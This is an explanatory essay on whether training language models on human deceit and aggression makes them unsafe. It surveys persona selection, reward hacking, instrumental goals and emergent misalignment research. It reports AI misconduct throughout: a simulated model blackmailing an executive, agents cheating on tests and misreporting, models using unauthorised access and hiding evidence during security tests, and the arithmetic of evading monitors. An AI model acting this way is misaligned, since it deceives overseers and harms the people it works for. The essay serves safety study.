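# Whether training AI on the whole of human character, including deceit and aggression, makes it unsafe

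## How human conduct gets into a language model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text. Developers train these models on a corpus, an enormous body of text, rather than writing their rules by hand. People wrote most of the corpus, which includes web pages, books, news articles, computer code and forum arguments. In that text people explain things and help each other, but they also lie, threaten, flatter and cheat. Does learning from all of it make the resulting AI system dangerous? If developers removed the deceit and aggression, would the system be safer, or would it only become worse at recognising lies and resisting manipulation?

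The law professor Martin Skladany (2025), in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, called on lawmakers to keep behavioural economics and neuroscience out of training data, because a model that has learned about human weaknesses could exploit them. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *AI's original sin is written into its training*, blamed a later stage of training, in which developers reward a model with numerical scores. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what each stage does.

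### Predicting the next word

The first and largest stage is pretraining. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text from the corpus, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program then compares this forecast with the token that did come next. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the actual token would have had a slightly higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is

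loss = −log p(actual next token | the text before it).

With natural logarithms, the loss at each token is about 0.7 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1/2, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1/100. Modern models often train on trillions of tokens in this way, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), and recent production systems train on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter.

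The formula for the training loss has no term for truth, kindness or legality. It gives a line from a phishing email the same weight as a line from a nursing manual, and the model lowers its loss by predicting each in its own style.

*The persona selection model*, a post by Anthropic, which makes Claude, compares the resulting model to an "incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine". The comparison is fair if one remembers how much a model must learn to autocomplete text accurately. Models begin with nothing like a dictionary, as a book excerpt in Fortune (2026) points out, and are never given one, yet by the end of training they have developed a way of representing what words mean. Similarly, a model needs something that does the job of long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, an example from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a longer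 Anthropic post with the same title.

A model also has to work out human conduct in this way. Marks and colleagues gave the start of a story to a base model, one that has had no training after pretraining. In the finished passage, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, unaware that he has been after the same job for months. David chooses his ambition over his friend and writes a reference so lukewarm that her chances are slim.

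That ending is plausible because of what the two characters know and want. Linda's request makes sense only if she does not know David's plans. David's lukewarm reference is a small but quite skilful deceit. It makes sense if he wants the job and would rather not admit it, since an open refusal might give him away. A model that did not track what each character wants and knows would have little reason to rate "lukewarm" above "glowing". Marks and colleagues conclude that the continuation requires a model of the beliefs, intentions and desires of both characters and of the story's implied author. A persona, in their terms, is any character, real or invented, that a language model can simulate in this way. Predicting a forum quarrel takes several personas at once, each with its own goals and temper.

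### From predictor to assistant

A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may write three more, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers can get answers by laying out the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and letting the model fill in the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues recount that Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations before the request. The model was still predicting text, but the added text made a helpful reply the most likely continuation.

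Many developers now follow pretraining with midtraining, a shorter stage that trains the model in the same way on selected data. The term is recent and loosely defined. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), it reportedly comes from a mid-2024 OpenAI job description. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers a working definition: midtraining uses less data than pretraining and more than the stage that follows, typically code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions, mixed with general text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its usual purpose as strengthening particular skills, such as reasoning or handling long documents, while keeping general ones. Developers can also use midtraining to shape character, as Anthropic has done by training models on stories and other descriptions of AI systems behaving admirably.

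Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, usually by a mixture of methods. The simplest is to train it to predict text as before, but on example conversations with good answers to imitate. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behavior more frequent. Olson compares the score to a dog's biscuit, where one answer might get +1.5 and a bad one −2.0. She argues that a model trained this way finds shortcuts, including deception, that earn the score without doing the job properly. This could happen even if the training text contained no liars, so her explanation directly competes with the idea that bad text makes bad AI.

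Post-training often uses orders of magnitude less data than pretraining, although Anthropic notes that the scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mainly selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, from the many that the base model can simulate. Much of the base model's text prediction survives this process. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6, which had already been post-trained, the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation, the model continued the text as if it were part of a data file, adding closing brackets and a software version number instead of writing a poem.

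### Describing a trait, acting it out, showing it

A trait here means a lasting pattern of conduct, such as deceitfulness or aggression, in a person, a character or a model. Deceit can appear in a document in several ways. The writer of a history of a banking fraud truthfully reports who lied to whom and how the fraud was discovered. In a thriller, the villain's lines are deceptive, but they are part of a story whose author may later expose him. In a scam email, the author is the one deceiving, and no narrator reports the deceit.

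A language model learns to predict what comes next in a text, and that depends on how the text frames bad conduct. A historian's sentence about a fraud is followed by more analysis, a villain's lie perhaps by a detective's investigation, and the start of a scam email most likely by the rest of the scam. Anthropic makes a related comparison between a child who learns to bully and a child who learns to play a bully in a school play. That comparison concerns conduct that a model practises in training. It is a reasonable guess that it also applies to text that a model only learns to predict, and that the frame around bad conduct may matter as much as the conduct itself.

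In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) sorted three million web pages from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, three collections that developers use for pretraining. They labelled a page "toxic" if it promoted a harm and "topical" if it only discussed one, which is close to the difference between showing harmful conduct and describing it.

| Collection | Toxic, all harms | Topical, all harms | Toxic, hate and violence | Topical, hate and violence |
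|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

Pages that discuss hatred and violence outnumber pages that promote them by about six to one in Common Crawl and nearly twelve to one in FineWeb. More than half of the toxic content in Common Crawl is sexual, which has little to do with aggression or deceit.

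These figures are rough because a language model did the sorting, and it had particular trouble with news pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it. Such pages are hard to classify partly because they describe aggression and also contain a real example of it. The categories also miss most of what matters for deceit. They cover guides to financial fraud and health disinformation, but not ordinary lying, flattery or betrayal, and there is no separate category for thriller villains. The story of David's reference would presumably count as safe.

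Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reported that a model can also pick up violent tendencies from text written by another AI model, even when that text contains no reference to violence.

### Knowledge, ability and propensity

A model trained on thousands of phishing emails may gain knowledge, ability, propensity, or some combination of these. Knowledge is information the model can draw on, such as what a phishing email looks like and why people fall for it. Ability is what the model can do at its best, such as writing a phishing email that would fool an accountant. Propensity is how often the model behaves a certain way when it could do otherwise, such as the share of cases in which it deceives when it could have been honest. A good fraud investigator has the knowledge and much of the ability, but ideally very little of the propensity. Researchers can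 test knowledge with a quiz and ability by asking for the model's best work, but to measure propensity they need to run many trials and count how often the behaviour occurs.

What a base model can do already differs from what it tends to do. Marks and colleagues point out that a base model can write high-quality code but often does not, because its training data contains plenty of poor code and good code is not always the most probable continuation.

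Context has a large effect on propensity at this stage. Mendu and colleagues gave six base models the openings of 10,376 passages from web pages and had them continue the text. The result was toxic about 76 per cent of the time when the opening was toxic, and about 12 per cent of the time when the opening was safe or only discussed a harm. These figures overstate the contrast, because the classifier scored the opening and continuation together, so a toxic opening counted towards a toxic result. The team had also cut the passages at points likely to bring out harmful continuations. Even so, it makes little sense to describe how aggressive a base model is without specifying the kind of document it is continuing.

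Propensity bears most directly on whether an assistant will deceive its users. Knowledge and ability can help a model write a scam for someone who asks for one, but a model also needs them to recognise a scam and warn the target. Skladany's proposal targets knowledge, and would ban research on framing, loss aversion, anchoring and herd behaviour from training sets. Yet he opens with a simulation in which chatbots that found messages about their replacement often threatened to expose an executive's affair. Such blackmail requires no behavioural economics, and a model could learn it from crime novels, which his ban would leave in the corpus. Removing text also need not lower knowledge and propensity equally, or at all.

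### Directions and steering

A language model turns each token of text into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and revises the list at each layer. These lists are the model's internal activity. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the difference between two lists has a direction. To find a direction for flattery, researchers record the internal activity on many examples with flattery and many without, average each group, and subtract the average without flattery from the average with it. The further a new list lies along this direction, the more strongly the model is representing flattery at that moment.

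In steering, researchers add a multiple of the same direction, v, to the model's internal activity h as it writes, replacing h with h + αv for a chosen number α. A positive α should make the model flatter more, and a negative α less, without changing its parameters. Zershaaneh Qureshi, writing about the researcher Owain Evans's work, calls this "something like an internal dial" but cautions that, while it helps control behaviour, it does not explain a model's full conception of an idea as complex as evil.

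Marks and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Templeton and colleagues found internal features, closely related to the directions just described, for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. These features were strongly active on passages in which people displayed those traits. When the researchers injected the same features into the model's activity, the Assistant became sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. So at least some of the features that represent human conduct in text can also shape the assistant's conduct. It is harder to say how much of an assistant's everyday misbehaviour arises this way.

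### Where developers can intervene

Developers who worry about the corpus can filter it by removing text before training. Deleting scam emails removes examples of deceit, but also examples from which a model might have learned to spot scams, and the filter has to distinguish scam emails from histories of fraud. Developers can instead upsample the kind of text they want more of, such as stories in which an AI system behaves well, by adding more of it, often machine-written. Upsampling leaves the bad examples in the corpus. Or developers can accept what the model has learned and steer it by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with a trait. Steering works only as well as that direction matches the trait they mean to change.

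## Three accounts of where harmful AI conduct comes from

People who worry about the corpus usually have something like this argument in mind, though they seldom write it out:

1. The corpus contains a great deal of human deceit and aggression.
2. A model that learns to predict this text comes to represent deceit and aggression internally.
3. Those representations can shape what the Assistant writes and does.
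4. Post-training does not fully displace them.
5. A capable AI agent that acts on them does harm.
6. So removing the deceit and aggression from the corpus would make AI systems safer.

An agent here is a model that acts as well as writes. It runs programs, sends messages and works through a task in many steps, sometimes for hours.

All five premises are empirical, but the evidence for them is uneven. The page counts by Mendu and colleagues support the claim about what the corpus contains, at least for aggression. The story of David's lukewarm reference suggests that models represent deceit, and the injected features for secrecy and sycophancy suggest that such representations can affect the Assistant. Experiments on personas and on models that turn broadly bad after narrow training can help show how often this happens in ordinary use. Comparing models before and after different kinds of post-training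 can show how much of a trait remains. Real incidents, including several in 2026, provide evidence about the harm that agents do. Researchers can test the conclusion directly by filtering a corpus, training a model on what is left and comparing it with one trained on the full corpus.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the bad conduct would not arise anyway from another source and filtering would leave the model able to recognise harm. Researchers have proposed three sources of such conduct: imitation of people, the rewards given in training, and the pursuit of goals in general. These can work together, but filtering would affect them very differently.

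### Imitating people who want things

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the imitation account. People have goals, so a model that simulates their personas is imitating something with goals. If a prompt reads like the diary of an employee about to lose a job, the model can infer without being told that such a person wants to keep it, and write or act accordingly. Bengio and colleagues worry about personas that would try to preserve themselves or gain more freedom if they were in the position of an AI system, perhaps by deceiving their users.

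Bengio and colleagues argue that a system that only imitates people could still be more dangerous than a person, because it learns from almost everyone at once and many copies of it can work in parallel and exchange information quickly. Ordinary human moral flaws could then do far more damage than they do in one person.

If this account is right, filtering should help considerably, because a model that had seen fewer liars would presumably have fewer to imitate. But the wish to survive or get ahead appears in mountaineering memoirs and job applications as well as in scam emails and thrillers, so a filter that removed everyone with such motives would leave very few people in the corpus.

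Bengio and colleagues propose changing what the model learns to do with the text rather than filtering it. Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. If the data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", a language model learns that people write such things. A Scientist AI would treat the fact that someone wrote it as an observation, and estimate separately whether it is true. The system would output probabilities rather than plans, and would have no lasting goals of its own.

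Under this design the lies could stay in the corpus, as evidence about people who lie. The system could predict what a deceiver will do without deceiving anyone itself, whereas filtering prevents a system from showing a trait only by giving up its ability to describe that trait. However, the 2025 paper is a research plan, and it says a real network would only approximate the ideal. In the short-term version, developers would further train an existing frontier model to act as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems. The guardrail would start with the same imitation of humans that the long-term plan is meant to avoid.

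### Rewarding the wrong thing

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of models on human ratings, presented the second account, which is also Olson's, to an audience in Toronto in November 2026. *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton argued that such training gives a system an incentive to score highly, which is different from teaching it to help. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

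Reward hacking, in which a system earns its score without doing what its designers intended, predates chatbots. In OpenAI's 2016 post *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a game-playing agent prioritized collecting reward over other measures of success. The agent learned by playing and had no accounts of human cheating to copy.

The incentive takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose that breaking a rule earns an agent an extra reward g, and that a monitor catches the breach with probability p and then subtracts a penalty c. On average, breaking the rule pays whenever

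g > p × c.

If a breach earns an extra reward of 1, the penalty is 5 and the monitor catches one breach in ten, the expected penalty is only 0.5, so training will favour the breach. This simplifies the analysis in Baum (2026), *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*. Baum argues that an agent trained in such conditions can come to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around instead of as evidence of what people want. More training may also make the agent better at evading the monitor, which lowers the chance of detection and further increases the expected reward for violations.

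Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera who studies how the brain learns, argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that a penalty for lying gives an AI system the same training signal as a penalty for getting caught lying. He expects the system to learn to avoid getting caught. If he is right, training meant to make a model honest could teach it to deceive.

Experiments support at least the simpler part of this account. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), researchers trained models on tasks where breaking a rule could raise the reward. On one task, the trained model did more real work but did some of it with resources it was not authorised to use. On another, its reported score rose almost to the maximum while its repairs got worse. Training mostly amplified violations that the starting model already committed. It also produced violations on tasks where the starting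 model had shown none, though the starting model might have committed them too rarely to be seen in 48 attempts per condition.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tried to find out whether a model was following its grader, the program or model that scores its work. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that the grader rewards a certain coding style while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The measure was

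grader gap = rate of the style when the grader favours it − rate of the style when the grader opposes it.

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues repeated the procedure on snapshots of an OpenAI model taken during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap grew over the run, while the model's preferences between the other authorities stayed near zero. They then gave the model a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Whether the model believed the grader rewarded honesty affected its honesty far more in the late snapshot than in the early one. The snapshots came from a single run and shared the same pretraining, so the change came from reinforcement learning.

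Filtering out human deceit would not remove this incentive, but it might change what a model believes about its grader or which shortcuts it knows. Højmark and colleagues used documents to instill such beliefs. In preliminary work at Anthropic, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training a model on documents that merely discuss reward hacking could increase or decrease how much it does it.

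AI models may also learn excuses for misconduct from human text. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment that gave coding agents a test that contradicted the written specification. Five of the seven models cheated, in 88 per cent of attempts overall. Some of them redefined which instruction counted, for instance by treating a prohibition as a rule for normal cases, and their reasoning often resembled the excuses that two sociologists collected from human offenders in the 1950s. Adding one sentence that stated which instruction took priority reduced the cheating to zero in 280 attempts. The models' training had not changed, so exposure to human wrongdoing does not by itself explain why they cheated.

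Reward and imitation can also combine. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and, at the same point in training, began to sabotage research and cooperate with bad actors. When the researchers framed the cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misconduct did not appear. Reward alone can't easily explain this, since the cheating was rewarded in both cases. The wider misconduct seems to depend on what cheating implies about the cheater, which a model can only have learned from text. This is roughly what the persona selection model would predict.

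The natural remedy for reward hacking is to fix the tasks and the graders. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano expects such fixes to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence. There are signs of progress on reward hacking itself. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

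### Needing to stay switched on

The third account begins with an agent that has some goal, which may be harmless. Suppose its job is to organise a conference over three months. It cannot do this if someone switches it off in the second week, and more money and wider access would make the work easier. Staying on and gaining resources are instrumental goals, meaning that they are useful for achieving something else. Bengio and colleagues argue that because these goals help with almost any aim, we should expect them in any sufficiently intelligent system that pursues goals. On this account, an agent could try to avoid being switched off without ever having read about the fear of death.

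Bengio and colleagues extend the argument to reward itself. A bear cub does tricks for fish, but a full-grown grizzly can simply take the fish from its trainer. In the same way, an AI system that understood its own training might see that its reward is a number in a computer's memory that it could set itself. People would try to stop it, so planning ahead would give it reason to prevent them from switching it off, and to deceive them about its intentions until it was strong enough to resist.

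The argument is valid for a system that maximises its expected long-run reward. It is much less clear whether training produces such a system, since it might instead produce a bundle of habits that don't aim at reward. According to a summary of his *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes regards instrumental goals of this kind as likely, though not inevitable, in sufficiently capable reward-trained agents that pursue particular outcomes.

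On this account, removing liars and bullies from the training data would change very little, since the agent could work out for itself that deceit is useful. Technical papers might be more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent would need a high level of understanding of computing and machine learning to foresee that reward tampering would succeed, and technical papers could provide it. Developers who want their models to do AI research are unlikely to remove those papers.

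Some conduct, such as the blackmail in the simulation that Skladany described, fits two accounts equally well. A model could write that threat because a cornered character in a novel would, or because it had worked out that blackmail might keep it running.

### Does a model have the traits it imitates?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the imitation account's assumption that an AI acquires the traits it learns to imitate. In an online supplement, *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, they observe that an AI that imitates a drunk person does not become drunk. They argue that children can learn to be cruel or kind because human brains are predisposed to both. An AI with a different architecture and origin lacks those predispositions, so it would not acquire either trait by reading about it. If they are right, filtering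 the corpus would not remove the real danger, and neither would filling it with examples of good people.

*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* develops the point with the example of a model that is told to play a grizzled sea captain but does not turn into one. It cites a long list of strange behaviour as evidence. One Claude model repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box, trying to protect them. ChatGPT has fed the delusions of vulnerable users, even though models readily explain, when asked, that doing so is harmful, so knowing what kindness requires evidently does not ensure kind conduct. But some of the listed behaviours look very human. One user found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would cheat on coding tasks, apologise when caught, and then cheat again where it was harder to spot.

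The best reply is that harm comes from conduct, whatever lies behind it. An AI imitating a drunk driver is not drunk, but if it controls a car, the car still crashes. Likewise, a model that plays a blackmailer and has access to a real email account sends a real threat. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, since they do not claim that models are only playing roles. They offer role-play as a simple alternative to the idea that an AI is whatever it talks like.

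The reply works much better for vices than for virtues. An imitated vice can do damage by appearing once, but an imitated virtue protects people only if it holds up under pressure and in situations unlike anything in training. In those conditions, it may matter a great deal whether the model is kind or is producing what a kind character would say. The objection therefore gives a reason to doubt that good text is enough, especially for systems much more capable than today's, but it does not make bad text harmless.

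### Human instincts without the jealousy

Byrnes thinks some mechanism in the human brain makes people tend to be nice to their friends and family. He thinks it would be good to understand this mechanism and perhaps build something like it into future AI. He is also interested in cluster B personality disorders, in which he thinks the mechanism does not work normally.

Byrnes is writing about a future AI that learns as the brain does, unlike current language models. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes the view of the brain behind this idea, in which the cortex is a general learning machine that starts out a bit like an untrained neural network. A "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains relatively fixed rules produced by evolution. In a brain-like AI, programmers would have to write the equivalent of those rules into the code of the reward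 function. They could then include the drives behind compassion and leave out others, such as jealousy, whatever the corpus contained.

Some of the drives may not separate so neatly, as one of Byrnes's own examples suggests. His chapter on symbol grounding and human social instincts describes an innate drive to feel liked and admired, especially by people we like and admire in turn. It is closely related to the pursuit of prestige and status. This drive could plausibly make a person considerate, a flatterer, or both at different times. Pride can also have both good and bad effects. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests that love of a subject can become part of a person's self-image, and that this is an important way people like Byrnes come to care about finding and sharing the truth. Removing pride from an AI as a vice might therefore also remove some of that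 honesty.

Language models raise the same difficulty. David needed to know what Linda believed in order to deceive her, and he would have needed the same understanding to break the news to her gently. Removing that understanding from a model would weaken both abilities. The inclination to misuse it may be easier to remove, as the example of the good fraud investigator suggests.

### Break-ins during security tests

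Several incidents in 2026 allow a rough comparison of the three accounts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. In each test, the model had to find hidden information in a fictional scenario. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

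Anthropic identified two faults. One was recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when this could cause harm. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it carry on. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger signs, its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped its attack once it realised its target was real. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four cases, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned task.

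This fits the more dramatic version of the goals account poorly, since no model tried to preserve itself or seize power for later use. Mythos 5 did look for money and accounts when it needed them to continue, which is instrumental reasoning on a small scale.

The reward account fits the evidence better, though not perfectly. In a simplified simulation of a different attack, a Claude variant that researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while eight other models without that training never did. Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for biased reasoning, and the most common form was reasoning that the tests would not check for a violation. If the model were steadily learning biased reasoning from rewards, one would expect the rate to rise during reinforcement learning. It did not, and Anthropic found no single root cause. Another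 influence may have been that many training tasks are simulations, so the models had often been right to assume that they were in one.

Baum argues that rewards can favour explaining away inconvenient evidence even when nobody scores the reasoning itself. People have the same failing, and the corpus must contain many examples of it, but the resemblance is only weak evidence that a model learned it by imitation.

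A separate incident looks more like human deceit. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In Christiano's account, reported by Field, the agent hid evidence of what it had done and created a second agent to pose as a user and pressure a human who stood in its way. People have long played this trick on one another online, and the model may well have learned it from them. It seems to have used the trick to finish its task. Filtering the training data might have removed the trick, but a capable agent with the same task could have looked for another.

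To test one remedy, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it on a wider range of tasks that teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks where only accepting failure earns a reward. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, biased reasoning averaged about 5.2 when the copy was made. It fell to 4.1 in the finished Mythos 5 and to 2.8 in the copy with the extra tasks. Both had learned from the same pretraining text, so the difference between them came from later training.

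## How a human trait can become a trait of the assistant

The extra tasks that made one copy of Mythos 5 less prone to biased reasoning may have built a new habit or brought out a more careful character that the model could already imitate. Marks and colleagues favour the second explanation. In their persona selection model, published in February 2026, post-training selects and refines the Assistant from characters learned in pretraining. If they are right, the liars and bullies in the pretraining data matter because later training can select them too, even by accident.

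### What an answer implies about its author

A base model can simulate real people, fictional characters, and AI systems both real and invented. Formatting the text as a dialogue with an "Assistant" narrows the range, but the Assistant could still be patient or sarcastic, and since it is an AI, it could resemble HAL 9000. In effect, the model assigns probabilities to the possible characters, and each post-training example changes those probabilities. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give the example's answer to its request. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

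This resembles Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief in the light of evidence:

new weight of a character ∝ old weight × probability that this character would give the answer,

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose a user asks for code that lets customers upload files. The answer in the training example works, but it also lets any visitor overwrite the files, and it gives no warning. Suppose too that there are only three possible Assistants. The starting weights and probabilities below are made up, to show the arithmetic.

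| Possible Assistant | Weight before | Chance of giving such an answer | Weight after one example | Weight after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 98% | 0.1% | 40% | 0.3% |
| Careless programmer | 1.9% | 5% | 39% | 16% |
| Saboteur | 0.1% | 50% | 21% | 84% |

For the saboteur, the product is 0.1% × 50% = 0.05%. The three products add up to 0.243%, so the saboteur's share is about 21 per cent. A saboteur would presumably harm people in other ways as well, so a narrow lesson that gives this character more weight could also affect the assistant's answers on other subjects, such as medical advice.

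The result depends heavily on how often the careless programmer would produce such holes. If carelessness produced them half the time, as sabotage does, the careless programmer would stay 19 times as likely as the saboteur after any number of examples, and training would produce a sloppy assistant instead of a hostile one. Researchers could therefore use the model to explain either outcome after the fact. To predict the outcome, they would need to estimate beforehand how often such code comes from malice.

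Actual training adjusts millions or billions of parameters and keeps no such table. Marks and colleagues consider the strict view, that fine-tuning (a further round of training, usually on a small dataset) only reweights characters, somewhat too strong for the evidence. But the looser version explains some odd results. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered as if it were living in the 19th century and stated that the United States has 38 states. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model responded in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Text that only describes an assistant can evidently change how the assistant behaves.

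Other behaviour is hard to explain unless the model is drawing on characters in its training text, because post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded it. One Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal, and the model named making paperclips as the goal, a common motive in stories of AI takeover.

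### From insecure code to praise for dictators

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad example leads to broad bad conduct. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that they fine-tuned a well-behaved model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. Most of its answers were still much like the original model's. Misaligned answers made up 20 per cent of the samples on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 that the team had fixed in advance.

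When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. This may be because a careful helper would also write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it, so by Bayes' rule the code is no longer evidence of sabotage.

Nadaf did not find the same contrast in the answers of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time after training on the educational version. The first step of training pushed the model slightly harder towards hostile answers when the code came without the educational framing. So the framing had some effect inside the model, but it is not yet clear how reliably it affects what a model writes.

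Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with many kinds of data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to between 17 and 35 per cent of general questions. When the models were trained on good advice in the same fields instead, the rate never exceeded 0.5 per cent.

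A model trained to give bad advice in one field can become bad in general, perhaps because a generally bad character is easier for training to find than a narrowly bad one. Owain Evans, who co-wrote the original study, told Qureshi that an assistant who is malicious about Python and kind about everything else would have a very strange personality, one that the pretraining data would not represent. He added that nobody has a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific behaviours. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a related argument by Soligo and colleagues that training reaches the broad solution more easily than the narrow one.

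*Knowingly Wrong* also starts from the finding that fine-tuning on maths problems with invalid solutions makes a model more inclined to evil, which is surprising because one would expect bad maths to suggest a poor student. The paper proposes that training a model against its own beliefs can induce misalignment. This fits the persona account quite well, because a character who knowingly gives a wrong answer is lying.

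The training examples need not look bad. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views. The team had kept politics out of the data, so the model could only have got those views from its earlier training. A general push towards badness would not fully explain how the model identified one particular person from scattered clues.

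A model can also learn a character that appears only when a particular subject comes up. In another of the team's experiments, a model was trained on recipes that contained something poisonous only if they involved fish or seafood. The model gave sensible suggestions for making money quickly, such as freelancing, unless the question was about the maritime industry, when it suggested stealing cargo from ships. An ordinary safety test probably wouldn't include questions about the sea, so it would miss this behavior.

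### Villains inside the model

These experiments examine a model's training data and outputs, but other researchers have looked for the villainous character in its internal activity. According to Marks and colleagues, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o before and after it became emergently misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment more strongly than any other. Adding it made the model's behaviour worse, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment. In pretraining documents, the same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

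The model seems to have used the same internal feature to represent a villain's speech and to produce its own, which is some of the most direct evidence that a trait can pass from text to the Assistant. According to Qureshi, an OpenAI model sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as adopting a "bad boy persona".

Vetter and colleagues looked for similar features in four models with downloadable weights and tried to trace them to text. In one Gemma model, adding a single feature produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent in the worst result from training on bad advice. Features picked at random almost never had this effect. The team then ran a million web pages through the models to see which ones activated the harmful features most. Fictional villains and stories of domination came up repeatedly, often on fan sites, but so did political blogs,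 sarcastic opinion pieces and first-person accounts of abuse. Removing everything that activates such features would therefore also remove some victims' testimony.

Vetter and colleagues next fine-tuned models on the pages they had found, but text about villains was not enough to make a model behave like one. With human-written pages, recast as answers to invented questions, the misalignment rate never rose above 4.6 per cent, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that another language model wrote, using the same pages as inspiration, raised the rate to as much as 10.8 per cent, with few incoherent answers. Question-and-answer pairs inspired by random pages had a weaker effect, so the subject matter contributed.

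Vetter and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model learns the villain character during pretraining and that fine-tuning ties this character to the Assistant's role. An answer in the Assistant's own voice contains much more evidence about the Assistant than a page about a villain does. The experiment does not show what would have happened if the villains had been missing from pretraining. It also used web pages from a public collection, because the models' developers do not disclose their training data.

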